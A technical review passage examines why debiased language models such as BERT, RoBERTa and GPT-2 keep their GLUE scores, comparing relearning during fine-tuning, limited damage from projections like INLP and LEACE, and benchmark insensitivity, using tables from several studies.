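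Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues (2023) found in *FineDeb* that retraining the output layer did not return a debiased BERT to its original LM score. They first retrained BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Jews" and "Christians", so that the sentence vectors would differ only as much as the word vectors do. They then froze the encoder and trained only the output layer to predict hidden words in more than 300,000 news articles. The gender-debiased model ended with an LM score of 77.70, against 84.17 for the original BERT and 85.01 for a BERT given only the output-layer training. The models debiased for race and religion scored 75.37 and 74.10.

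Saravanan and colleagues don't report a score from before they trained the output layer, so we don't know how much that training repaired. Their method also changes weights throughout the encoder, which probably distorts the vectors far more than deleting one direction does. Retraining only the output layer of a projected GPT-2 would show how much of its doubled perplexity comes from a mismatch between that layer and the altered vectors.

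### Does recovery grow with the training data?

If fine-tuning restores lost information gradually, models should recover more as training steps and task data increase, and tasks with the least data should show the largest remaining losses. Meade and colleagues trained for three passes over each task's data in batches of 32 examples, which comes to about 37,000 steps on MNLI and about 230 on RTE.

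Their results by task allow a rough test. The table shows the average change in score for the four projected models that had clearly lost language modelling ability before fine-tuning (BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2 with INLP, and GPT-2 with SentenceDebias). It leaves out WNLI.

| Task | Fine-tuning steps (approx.) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 37,000 | +0.1 |
| QQP | 34,000 | −0.1 |
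| QNLI | 9,800 | +0.1 |
| SST-2 | 6,300 | −0.1 |
| CoLA | 800 | +1.1 |
| STS-B | 540 | +0.1 |
| MRPC | 350 | +0.1 |
| RTE | 230 | +0.7 |

The prediction fails, since no small task shows a loss and the two largest changes are gains on small tasks. These gains are probably noise. Kenneweg and colleagues warn that identical BERT fine-tuning runs can differ by up to 5% because the graphics card's computations are not fully repeatable. Noise of that size could easily hide a one-point loss on RTE, but a large loss in all four models would be much harder to miss.

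A defender of relearning can reply that 230 steps are plenty, since one step halved the error in the worked example. But if recovery is that fast, scores taken at the end of fine-tuning look the same whether the model recovered something or never lost it, so the unchanged GLUE scores don't support either view. Telling the two apart would require scores for both the debiased model and its original from the first few dozen steps, or from training on a few dozen examples. No such learning curves seem to have been published.

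The prediction is more accurate for the methods that retrain the weights. RoBERTa with dropout and ALBERT with CDA each lost more than five points on RTE, but less than one point on any of the four largest tasks. BERT with dropout is a partial exception, because it lost points on CoLA without a corresponding loss on RTE.

### A recovery curve for a different kind of damage

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tracked recovery over time, although they damaged their models by pruning. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model again on the same task.

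| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After 2 passes of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 4 passes | 0.924 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 |

Nearly all of the recovery came within two passes through the data. Lo and colleagues also found that the pruned concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts. The relearning explanation requires this kind of rerouting, which here occurred in a real network instead of a two-number example.

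But the retraining used the same labels that had first taught the task, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes, so two passes of fresh learning might have achieved much of the same result. A control experiment by Lo and colleagues strengthens that doubt. When they pruned random neurons from DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219 and then rose to 0.453 over eight passes. Recovery was slower but complete, even though the pruning had targeted no concept. The experiment makes fast recovery plausible but doesn't show that it happens in projected models.

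### Forgetting that fine-tuning did not repair

Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* that a longer and harsher debiasing procedure lowered GLUE scores. Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. If fine-tuning reliably restored what debiasing removed, the GLUE scores should have stayed intact.

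They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions with a gender stereotype, such as nurse, and added a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. This gave 6.1 gigabytes of text, compared with the 160 gigabytes RoBERTa was originally trained on. They trained all of RoBERTa's weights on this text for 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned the result on eight GLUE tasks. For each task they tried several learning rates, averaged five runs at each, and reported the best average. As a control, they repeated the procedure on the same sentences without swapping any words.

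| Task | RoBERTa | Retrained, swapped text | Retrained, unswapped text | GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| QQP | 91.8 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 50.5 |
| STS-B | 90.7 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| MRPC | 91.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| RTE | 78.4 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Average | 86.5 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 83.3 |

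Retraining on the swapped text lowered scores by 6.3 points on average. CoLA and RTE account for almost nine-tenths of that drop, while none of the four largest tasks lost more than 0.7 points. This pattern fits the data-size prediction. It fits fresh learning equally well, because a model can learn MNLI from 393,000 labelled pairs even if it starts from a worse position. Fatemi and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that tasks with more fine-tuning data depend less on the quality of pre-training.

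Most of the damage also came from long training on a small and narrow body of text, not from the changes to gender, since retraining on the unswapped sentences already accounted for 5.1 of the 6.3 points lost. CoLA fell to 40.2 without any swapping, so errors introduced by swapping can explain very little of its drop. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that such errors may have hurt CoLA, for instance when a pronoun changed but a rare noun such as "spinster" did not.

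The length of the retraining helps explain why this result differs from the survey's. The average GLUE score was 82.7 after 20,000 steps, 80.7 after 50,000 and 80.2 after 100,000. For CDA, Meade and colleagues trained for only 2,000 steps and, even with larger batches, used about 4% as many text sequences. Their RoBERTa lost 0.3 points on GLUE. When Fatemi and colleagues retrained BERT for 10,000 steps, on text much closer in size and source to its original training data, it lost only 0.7 points.

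Their remedy, GEEP (Gender Equality Prompt), avoids about half of the average loss by freezing the entire model. It trains only a new, randomly initialised vector for each of 303 profession names, adding parameters equal to about 0.2% of RoBERTa's weight count. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person in sentences about professions, GEEP raised accuracy from 50.9% to 64.5%, compared with 57.3% for full retraining.

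GEEP still lost 3.2 points on GLUE, which Fatemi and colleagues attribute to the new vectors having learned from less text than the old ones. But a 13.6-point drop on CoLA is odd when only 303 words had their vectors replaced, unless professions are unusually common in CoLA's sentences. Unstable fine-tuning on a small task may partly explain the drop.

These losses refute the general claim that fine-tuning repairs all the effects of debiasing. They are weaker evidence against the claim that fine-tuning relearns information blocked by a projection. Long retraining overwrites the weights that held the information, whereas INLP and SentenceDebias leave every weight unchanged, so fine-tuning only has to learn a way around the projection. Freezing the encoder can show whether the tasks need the blocked information at all, because a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the projection.

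## The case that debiasing removed little that the tasks need

If a task doesn't use what a projection deletes, its score will hold up whether or not fine-tuning restores anything. So the limited-damage explanation, unlike the relearning explanation, predicts that GLUE scores will hold up even when the encoder can't adapt, either because debiasing came after fine-tuning or because the encoder stayed frozen.

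### How many dimensions each method deletes

In the survey, INLP ran for 80 rounds and could delete up to three dimensions in each, for a total of 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions (31%). The true number may be lower, because the rows of a classifier can overlap and this calculation counts them separately. The same calculation in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gave 820 directions for one property, which is more than BERT's 768 dimensions.

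SentenceDebias usually deletes one, or 0.13%, although Meade and colleagues don't give the number they used.

A simple model shows what these numbers might mean for a task. Suppose that positive and negative film reviews differ only in their average vectors, that the noise around both averages is equal in all directions, and that the deleted directions are random. The best linear classifier then has accuracy $\Phi(D/2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the averages in units of the noise's standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Deleting $m$ of $d$ dimensions multiplies $D^2$ by about $1 - m/d$. If accuracy starts at 92%, deleting one dimension lowers it by about 0.01 percentage points, and deleting 240 lowers it to 88%.

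Real vectors are much less uniform than this. Still, the count alone suggests that SentenceDebias should not harm even a frozen encoder, while INLP could lower its scores by a few points.

### LEACE and the smallest sufficient change

INLP deletes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

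For an attribute with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average, and $w$ the weights of the best least-squares classifier. The LEACE formula then reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\delta\cdot w}\,\delta$$

INLP also uses $w$ to measure how much gender a vector contains, but it subtracts along $w$, whereas LEACE subtracts along $\delta$. Applying the LEACE formula to both averages turns their difference into $\delta - \delta = 0$, so one step is enough. An INLP step leaves some difference unless $w$ and $\delta$ are parallel, and they usually aren't, because a good classifier also accounts for correlations between the numbers in a vector.

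For example, suppose vectors have two numbers, with averages of $(1, 0)$ for "she" sentences and $(-1, 0)$ for "he" sentences, and the numbers are correlated so that $w = (1, -1)$. INLP moves the averages to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$. A new classifier can still tell the two groups apart, so a second round deletes the one remaining dimension and nothing is left. LEACE moves both averages to $(0, 0)$ in one step, with $\delta = (2, 0)$. It changes a vector such as $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, leaving the second number unchanged.

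For a label with k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so the three-way gender label in the survey would need two, compared with INLP's maximum of 240. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common tag would.

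The formula also implies that erasure is harmless when the direction that best predicts gender is at a right angle to the direction that best predicts a task's label, after the space is rescaled so that the vectors vary equally in all directions (whitening). If the angle between these directions is $\theta$ and a linear model could explain a share $R^2$ of the label's variance before LEACE, it can explain $R^2(1 - \cos^2\theta)$ afterwards. At $\cos\theta = 0.1$, the loss is 1% of $R^2$. The loss becomes serious only when the two directions are similar.

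Newer methods are designed to prevent that loss too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses one called SPLINCE, which blocks linear prediction of the attribute while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. It also points out that both methods' guarantee has a gap, because even with equal averages, a linear score can sometimes rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

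### Debiasing after fine-tuning

The encoder cannot relearn anything if debiasing is the last step. Kenneweg and colleagues, who debiased BERT after fine-tuning it, also measured its accuracy on three GLUE tasks. They mention no retraining of the task classifier after debiasing. Even if they did retrain it, the encoder would have had no chance to adapt unless they also trained its weights again. The results are averages of five runs:

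| Task | Fine-tuned BERT | After SentenceDebias | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 78.3% | 78.1% | 76.5% |
| SST-2 | 87.0% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| QNLI | 81.7% | 80.3% | 81.4% |

The average loss is about one point for either method. If Kenneweg and colleagues' reported margins are standard deviations, the SentenceDebias losses on SST-2 and QNLI exceed three standard errors, so they are probably real. In the survey, projection before fine-tuning caused no overall loss outside WNLI. Relearning could therefore account for a difference of roughly one point.

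However, this test is easier for a projection to pass. The projection acts after the layers below have computed whether a review is positive, and fine-tuning has made that result prominent in the final vector. Deleting gender at this point doesn't show whether the layers needed it to compute the result, or whether a pre-trained vector, which has not been fine-tuned for any task, would lose more.

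Liang and colleagues report similarly small losses of one to three percent for linear classifiers on debiased vectors, including a fall from 91.3 to 90.6 on QNLI. But the instructions for their code, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, give a single command that turns on both debiasing and the training of BERT's weights. If the published scores came from that command, BERT could have adapted to the projection.

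Dawkins and colleagues got the most mixed results. They applied 74 combinations of projections to a BERT model already fine-tuned for natural language inference and tested it on SNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Projection | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| SentenceDebias | 89.0% |
| Their own, one direction of the final sentence vector | 84.6% |
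| The same, softened | 88.5% |
| One direction each in layer 12 and the final vector | 80.4% |
| One direction each in layers 11 and 12 and the final vector | 70.6% |
| Worst of the 74 combinations | 65.6% |

Their own projection of the final vector is, as they note, conceptually the same as SentenceDebias. Yet their projection lowered performance by 4.3 points while SentenceDebias did not lower it at all, so the result depends heavily on how one estimates the gender direction. The softened version subtracts only a fraction of the gender component, equal to the share of variance that the direction explains, and avoids most of the loss.

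Projecting inside the network did much more harm, because the later layers had learned to work with unprojected vectors and received no further training to adjust to the change.

### Frozen encoders

A frozen encoder gives a stricter test, because no fine-tuning has adapted its vectors to the task. Ravfogel and colleagues used a frozen BERT to predict 28 professions from short biographies. They trained 300 gender classifiers and used them to remove up to 300 dimensions from BERT's vectors, then fitted a new profession classifier to what remained. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

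Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test with LEACE, which needs only one direction for binary gender. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% with the old profession classifier and to 78.1% with a new one. (The new classifier also brought back some bias: the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised their profession had fallen from 0.198 to 0.084, and rose again to 0.158.)

With a refitted classifier, removing one direction lowered performance by 1.2 points, and removing up to 300 lowered it by 5.7. Most of INLP's damage here apparently comes from removing directions that LEACE would have kept. Some of those directions did carry information about gender, though. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on a single profession, to remove differences between, say, male and female nurses that an average over all professions can hide.

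Professions are also a hard case for debiasing, because gender helps to predict them. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues varied this kind of correlation directly. They trained a classifier to label tweets as happy or sad, used INLP to remove the author's race from its hidden layer, and retrained only the last layer. The dataset always had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and of Black and white authors, but the share of happy tweets by Black authors varied:

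| Happy tweets by Black authors | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

INLP lowered accuracy by one point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and by 15 to 17 points when they were strongly related. Part of the larger drop came from losing a shortcut, since a classifier using only the author's race would be right 80% of the time in the last row. But accuracy fell well below the 75% that the debiased classifier reached on balanced data, so INLP must also have removed some information about sentiment.

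Whether a sentence is grammatical, or means the same as another, presumably has little to do with gender. If so, most GLUE tasks resemble the first row of the table, and we should expect a loss of about a point even without relearning.

### Why perplexity can rise anyway

SentenceDebias could double GPT-2's perplexity even though projections remove so little, probably because the projected vectors don't match the old output layer. This explanation is an inference, but the arithmetic shows how large the effect could be.

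The output layer scores each word $i$ by taking the dot product of its own vector $e_i$ with $h$. Deleting a direction $v$ from $h$ changes that score by

$$-(h\cdot v)(e_i\cdot v)$$

Suppose $h \cdot v$ stays near 10, varying between 9 and 11 with the gender of the sentence, and $e_i \cdot v$ is 0.1 for one word and −0.1 for another. Deleting $v$ then lowers the first word's score and raises the second's by about 1 each. This divides the first word's odds relative to the second by about $e^2$, or 7.4, in every sentence, whether or not it mentions a man or a woman. The model has lost only the information in the small variation around 10, but its predictions are badly off. A refitted output layer could correct nearly all of the error by adding a separate constant to each word's score.

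SentenceDebias subtracts the whole component along $v$, including its average. LEACE subtracts only the deviation from the average, so it would leave the 10 in place. Drechsel and Herbold's results for GPT-2 fit this account. LEACE barely changed the model's LM score, while SentenceDebias lowered it by more than three points. But the two methods also delete different directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the average.

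Word prediction also requires the output layer to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a two-class classifier needs only one direction in the vector. A deletion can therefore disrupt many word predictions without affecting the direction that a task uses.

### Amnesic probing and random directions

Removing any dimensions from a model's vectors might do some harm, so a test of whether the model uses a particular property has to separate the loss of the property from the loss of dimensions. Elazar and colleagues devised amnesic probing to do this. They remove a property from BERT's vectors with INLP, pass the result to the original word-prediction layer, and measure how often BERT still predicts the right word. They then repeat the test after deleting the same number of random directions. If deleting the property does more harm, the model was using the property or something closely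 correlated with it.

These are their results for hidden words:

| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy before | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.71% | 57.46% | 56.89% |
| Named entities | 95 | 57.71% | 56.88% | 48.39% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 240 | 56.98% | 54.55% | 33.28% |
| Part of speech, fine | 675 | 56.98% | 24.69% | 6.01% |

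The row for coarse parts of speech covers 240 directions, the most that INLP could delete from BERT for gender. Deleting 240 random directions lowered the score by only 2.4 points, even though the output layer could not adapt. Deleting 240 directions that encode parts of speech lowered it by almost 24 points. BERT evidently has spare dimensions, as the limited-damage explanation requires, but some dimensions are much more important than others.

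Judging roughly from these results, INLP for gender raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity no more than one would expect from deleting that many dimensions of any kind. Elazar and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each deletion moved BERT's predicted probabilities. It was 0.45 for the 240 random directions and 3.36 for the part-of-speech directions. If BERT's original probabilities were accurate and the figures use natural logarithms, the divergence equals the rise in average log loss, so random deletion would multiply pseudo-perplexity by $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.6. INLP for gender multiplied it by 1.4 in the survey, though the texts and set-ups differ.

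A linear classifier trained on BERT's vectors could tell with about 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, yet deleting that information hardly affected word prediction. When the words were not hidden, deleting it raised prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. A model can therefore encode a property in an easily readable form without depending on it at that layer. The same may be true of gender in GLUE tasks, which would mean that removing it does little damage.

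Elazar and colleagues added a second control to test whether INLP had deleted anything besides the property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra 32-number vector and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech, this raised accuracy from 33.28% after the deletion to 66.49%, which is higher than before the deletion. Part of that gain comes from giving the model a correct label that it previously had to infer. Still, the result shows that a retrained output layer can predict words well from vectors that have lost up to 240 dimensions.

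INLP's extra deletions can still distort such experiments. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. They argue that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to the loss of the property because INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions.

### What limited damage cannot explain

Deleting only a few directions can still badly damage a model. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA models greatly worsened their predictions, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Removing a single direction with RLACE also badly damaged GPT-2's language modelling. The limited-damage explanation therefore depends on what the deleted directions encode, not just how many there are.

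The evidence that debiasing removed little that GLUE tasks need is indirect. The experiments with random directions measured word prediction, and the frozen-encoder tests used professions and tweets. Nobody seems to have run either test on GLUE with the survey's debiased models. If INLP with a frozen encoder lowered GLUE scores by several points and random deletion did not, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning restores something the tasks need. If neither changed the scores, relearning would not be needed to explain the debiased models' GLUE results.

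The explanation is also weaker for INLP than for SentenceDebias. INLP lowered scores by 5.7 points on professions with a frozen encoder and by about one point on GLUE tasks when applied after fine-tuning, but it did not lower them overall when applied before fine-tuning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but fine-tuning may have repaired some damage.

The hardest case for this view is ALBERT with CDA, whose LM score fell sharply while its GLUE score hardly changed. CDA trains the encoder and the output layer together, so a mismatch between a changed encoder and an old output layer cannot explain the fall. Either fine-tuning repaired a damaged encoder, or the damage affected something that GLUE hardly tests.

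## The case that GLUE cannot detect the damage

A debiased model could stay damaged and still keep its GLUE score if GLUE rarely tests what the model lost. The damage may affect only sentences about men, women and stereotyped occupations, and GLUE may contain too few of these to lower the average score noticeably. Or the damage may affect all text, but GLUE's tasks may require so little of what a model learns in pre-training that even a badly damaged model scores well.

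### Scoring the gendered examples separately

In a 2023 study, Kaneko and colleagues tested whether debiasing harms BERT's performance on gendered examples. They used CDA, dropout debiasing, and context debiasing, Kaneko and Bollegala's method of training the vectors of words such as "doctor" towards a right angle with gender. They fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task with and without each method. They then scored it on all the development examples, and separately on those with female words such as "she", male words such as "he", and occupations such as "nurse".

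CDA changed the scores by these amounts, in points:

| Task | All examples | Change | Examples with female words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | −1.36 | 174 | −3.42 |
| MNLI | 9,832 | −0.55 | 3,467 | −0.90 |
| MRPC | 408 | −0.96 | 101 | −1.28 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | −1.13 | 2,149 | −1.42 |
| QQP | 40,430 | −0.21 | 7,415 | −0.69 |
| RTE | 277 | −1.16 | 113 | −1.21 |
| SST-2 | 872 | −0.11 | 187 | −0.81 |
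| STS-B | 1,500 | −1.01 | 513 | −1.95 |
| WNLI | 71 | −2.82 | 27 | −3.07 |

The change in score was worse on examples with female words than on the full set in all 27 comparisons, which covered nine tasks and three methods. Averaged over the tasks, CDA lowered scores by 1.03 points on all examples and by 1.64 on those with female words. The losses were 0.33 and 0.59 points for dropout, and 0.30 and 0.63 for context debiasing. In some cases, scores rose slightly overall but fell slightly on examples with female words. For example, context debiasing raised accuracy on SST-2 by 0.22 points overall but lowered it by 0.15 on reviews with female words.

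MNLI shows how the dilution works. Its overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on the 3,467 examples with female words and on the 6,365 without, so the change $x$ on the examples without female words must satisfy

$$\frac{3467 \times (-0.90) + 6365 \times x}{9832} = -0.55$$

which gives $x = -0.36$. Examples with female words therefore lost two and a half times as much accuracy as the others, but they make up only 35% of the task, so the overall figure is closer to the smaller loss.

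Kaneko and colleagues also varied the strength of CDA for QQP, MNLI and QNLI, the three largest tasks, by swapping the gendered pronouns in a growing share of the training examples, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the share grew, so did the losses on examples with female words, male words and occupations, but the overall loss on QQP and MNLI rose and fell. A separate test confirmed that more swapping meant less bias. The model became more likely to recognise that "The driver owns a cabinet" neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a cabinet". Kaneko and colleagues conclude that whole-benchmark scores consistently underestimate what debiasing does to a model.

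### How few answers the losses represent

Many of these losses amount to one or two answers. On SST-2, a loss of 0.81 points on 187 sentences is about 1.5 sentences. The female-word losses on MRPC, RTE and WNLI are also about one answer each. Even the most striking loss, 3.42 points on CoLA, probably represents only two or three sentences. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, and if a model accepts sentences at about that rate, misjudging another 1.4% of sentences lowers its Matthews correlation by 3.4 points. Only the losses on MNLI, QNLI and QQP involve more answers, roughly 31, 31 and 51.

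Kaneko and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many runs they averaged. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how large a difference between two models must be for a GLUE task to detect it with a probability of at least 80%. On the full test sets, the threshold was 0.67 points for MNLI, 1.02 for SST-2, 1.62 for MRPC and 5.26 for WNLI. The threshold is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the sample size, so for 187 SST-2 sentences it would be about 3.2 points. By this scaling, QNLI is the only task scored by accuracy on which CDA lowers the score for female-word examples by more than the threshold.

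Dilution is even harder to establish, because the evidence for it is a difference between two drops in score. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same small model twice on MNLI and found that one copy was right and the other wrong on 6.4% of the examples. With that much disagreement, the gap between female-word examples and the others would vary by about half a point by chance alone. The gap that Kaneko and colleagues found on MNLI, the difference between −0.90 and −0.36, is about the same size.

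The agreement among all 27 comparisons is better evidence than any single figure, but the comparisons are not independent. Within each task, all three methods are compared with the same original BERT, so if that model happened to do unusually well on the female-word examples, every debiased version would look worse on them.

Even if we take the figures at face value, the hidden damage is small. Examples with female words should be among those that debiasing harms most, yet performance on them fell by an average of 0.6 points for two of the methods and 1.6 for CDA. These results fit the view that debiasing does limited damage about as well as the claim that GLUE misses serious damage.

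### Male words in nearly every example

The counts of gendered examples look wrong. Kaneko and colleagues find male words in all 71 WNLI examples, 98% of QNLI and 90% of MNLI. QNLI pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of these pairs mention a man. The search probably matched parts of words, such as "he" in "the" and "her" in "there" and "other". Kaneko and colleagues don't describe their matching procedure, so this is an inference from the counts.

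If the suspected error is real, the female-word group also contains many sentences that have nothing to do with women, and the loss on the sentences that do could be larger than reported. But the error would also undermine the comparison for male words, because a group that contains 98% of a task can hardly differ from the whole task. This overlap may be why the curves for male-word examples and for all examples look similar on QNLI. The counts, which put male words in 79% of all examples, also contradict the claim by Kaneko and colleagues that only a small fraction of GLUE concerns gender.

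Some of the results are difficult to reconcile with these counts:

- Context debiasing raised QNLI accuracy by 0.25 points overall but lowered it by 0.06 on the 5,371 examples with male words. Accuracy on the remaining 92 would have to have risen by about 18 points.
- In the experiment with growing shares of swapped text, the loss on MNLI's male-word examples increased while the overall loss rose and fell. Male-word examples outnumber the others by nine to one, so the others would have to swing about nine times as far in the opposite direction to cancel the increase.
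- CDA lowered accuracy by 2.71 points on the six WNLI examples that mention occupations. One answer out of six is worth 16.7 points, so this figure would require averaging at least 37 runs of each model.

The pattern is also weaker outside the female-word group. With CDA, the RTE score fell 1.16 points overall but only 1.02 on examples with male words and 1.13 on those with occupations. With dropout, the score again fell slightly less on male-word examples than overall.

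### Debiasing during fine-tuning

The experiment also provides little evidence about repair, because Kaneko and colleagues applied the debiasing methods during fine-tuning. CDA, for instance, added swapped copies of the task's own training examples. There was no earlier damage for fine-tuning to undo. The group's previous study, *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022), had applied the same three methods in a separate phase before fine-tuning, which is the order that the relearning explanation concerns.

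Unlike INLP and SentenceDebias, none of the methods deletes directions with a fixed projection. Context debiasing comes closest, but it only adjusts weights, which further training can change.

CDA may also lower scores by introducing errors. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* gives the example of a word-list program that changed "kiss her friends cheek" to "kiss him friends cheek". In CoLA's training data, such a sentence would keep the label "grammatical", and a model that learned from it would get worse at the task for reasons unrelated to gender stereotypes.

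*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) also tests more careful swapping, using a neural network trained to rewrite the gender, race or age of people in a text and adjust the surrounding words to match. RoBERTa pre-trained on rewritten text averaged 84.65 on six GLUE tasks, compared with 84.29 for the original. The paper leaves out the other tasks because too few of their examples could be rewritten. Fine-tuning on rewritten task data, which is closer to what Kaneko and colleagues did, lowered the average by 0.4 to 0.9 points and CoLA by 1.0 to 1.7. These are medians of five runs. Kaneko and colleagues' overall CoLA loss of 1.36 points is therefore believable, and bad grammar is probably not its main cause.

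The same rewriting network directly measures how much GLUE answers depend on such words. When it rewrote the development examples of five tasks, the original RoBERTa changed 4.7% of its answers on average, from 2.2% on QNLI to 7.6% on QQP. GLUE evidently tests little that depends on who a sentence is about. The limited-damage and insensitive-benchmark explanations both predict this, and differ only on whether the model has lost something that matters outside GLUE.

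### Damage to ordinary text

A shortage of gendered examples in GLUE cannot explain why it would miss the largest losses in perplexity. SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5 on Wikipedia articles, most of which are not about gender. Suppose a fifth of the text involved gender and the model predicted the rest as well as before. The average log loss rose by $\ln(65.5/30.2) = 0.77$ per token, so on the gendered fifth it would have to rise by 3.9, which multiplies perplexity by nearly 50. It is much more likely that the damage extends to ordinary text, and GLUE has plenty of that. In that case, GLUE could miss the damage only if its tasks don't need much of the ability that perplexity measures.

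GLUE can certainly register severe damage. When Kaneko and Bollegala applied context debiasing before fine-tuning, the average score on their five tasks changed as follows:

| Model | Original | Debiased | Same procedure with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |

The last column is a control in which Kaneko and Bollegala randomly picked which words to separate, drawing on their lists of gendered words and occupations. RoBERTa and ALBERT lost slightly more in the control than in the real procedure, so the damage came from the extra training, not specifically from removing gender stereotypes. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose pre-trained information in the process.

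RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.8% to 78.1%, even though the task has 67,000 training examples that could help repair the damage. This is evidence against any general claim that GLUE cannot detect damage. But the damage here may have been nearly total, since a RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training, reaches 82.0% on SST-2 in a different study. The question for debiasing is whether GLUE can detect less extreme damage.

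### Pre-training on shuffled words

The 82.0% figure comes from Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, who tested how much GLUE depends on a model having learned word order. They pre-trained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, after shuffling the words of every sentence so that none stayed in its original position. They then fine-tuned the model on normal text and compared it with one pre-trained on the same sentences unshuffled. The scores are averages of five fine-tuning runs, and the last column shows how much of pre-training's benefit remained after the shuffling.

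| Task | Random weights | Shuffled pre-training | Normal pre-training | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 81.5 | about 91 | 91.3 | at least 97% |
| QNLI | 62.2 | 89.1 | 92.5 | 89% |
| MRPC | 70.3 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 84% |
| MNLI | 65.7 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 83% |
| RTE | 53.0 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 75% |
| SST-2 | 82.0 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 72% |

On these tasks and PAWS, a paraphrase test in which word order matters, the shuffled model scored an average of only 3.3 points lower. The drop on CoLA was much larger, from 52.5 to 31.1, but the normal model's CoLA scores had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs.

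Without fine-tuning, the damage was much more obvious. Sinha and colleagues asked the models to choose between the singular and plural form of a hidden verb, in sentences with another noun between the verb and its subject. The normal model chose correctly 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing would give 50%. On another set of grammatical contrasts, accuracy fell from 88% to 71%. A third test showed almost no difference, but its results were very noisy.

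Debiasing produces the same pattern. A steady GLUE score is therefore not proof that a model still predicts text well. The shuffling also removed much more than a gender projection does, so the projection's close-to-zero effect on GLUE is unsurprising.

Sinha and colleagues had to choose between the same two explanations as the debiasing researchers. Either the tasks don't need word order, or the models learned it during fine-tuning. To separate the two, they shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, then tested the models on normal sentences. Accuracy on QQP and QNLI fell only slightly, so these tasks need little information about word order. It fell noticeably on the others, especially CoLA and RTE, so fine-tuning on normal text had been teaching the models something about order. Since the models had got little of that information from pre-training, they were mostly learning it for the first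 time rather than recovering it.

An equivalent test for debiasing would remove gendered words from the fine-tuning data. If a debiased model still matched the original model's score, the task would not need the information that debiasing removed. If its score fell more than the original's, fine-tuning had probably been supplying that information.

### Word order that survived the shuffling

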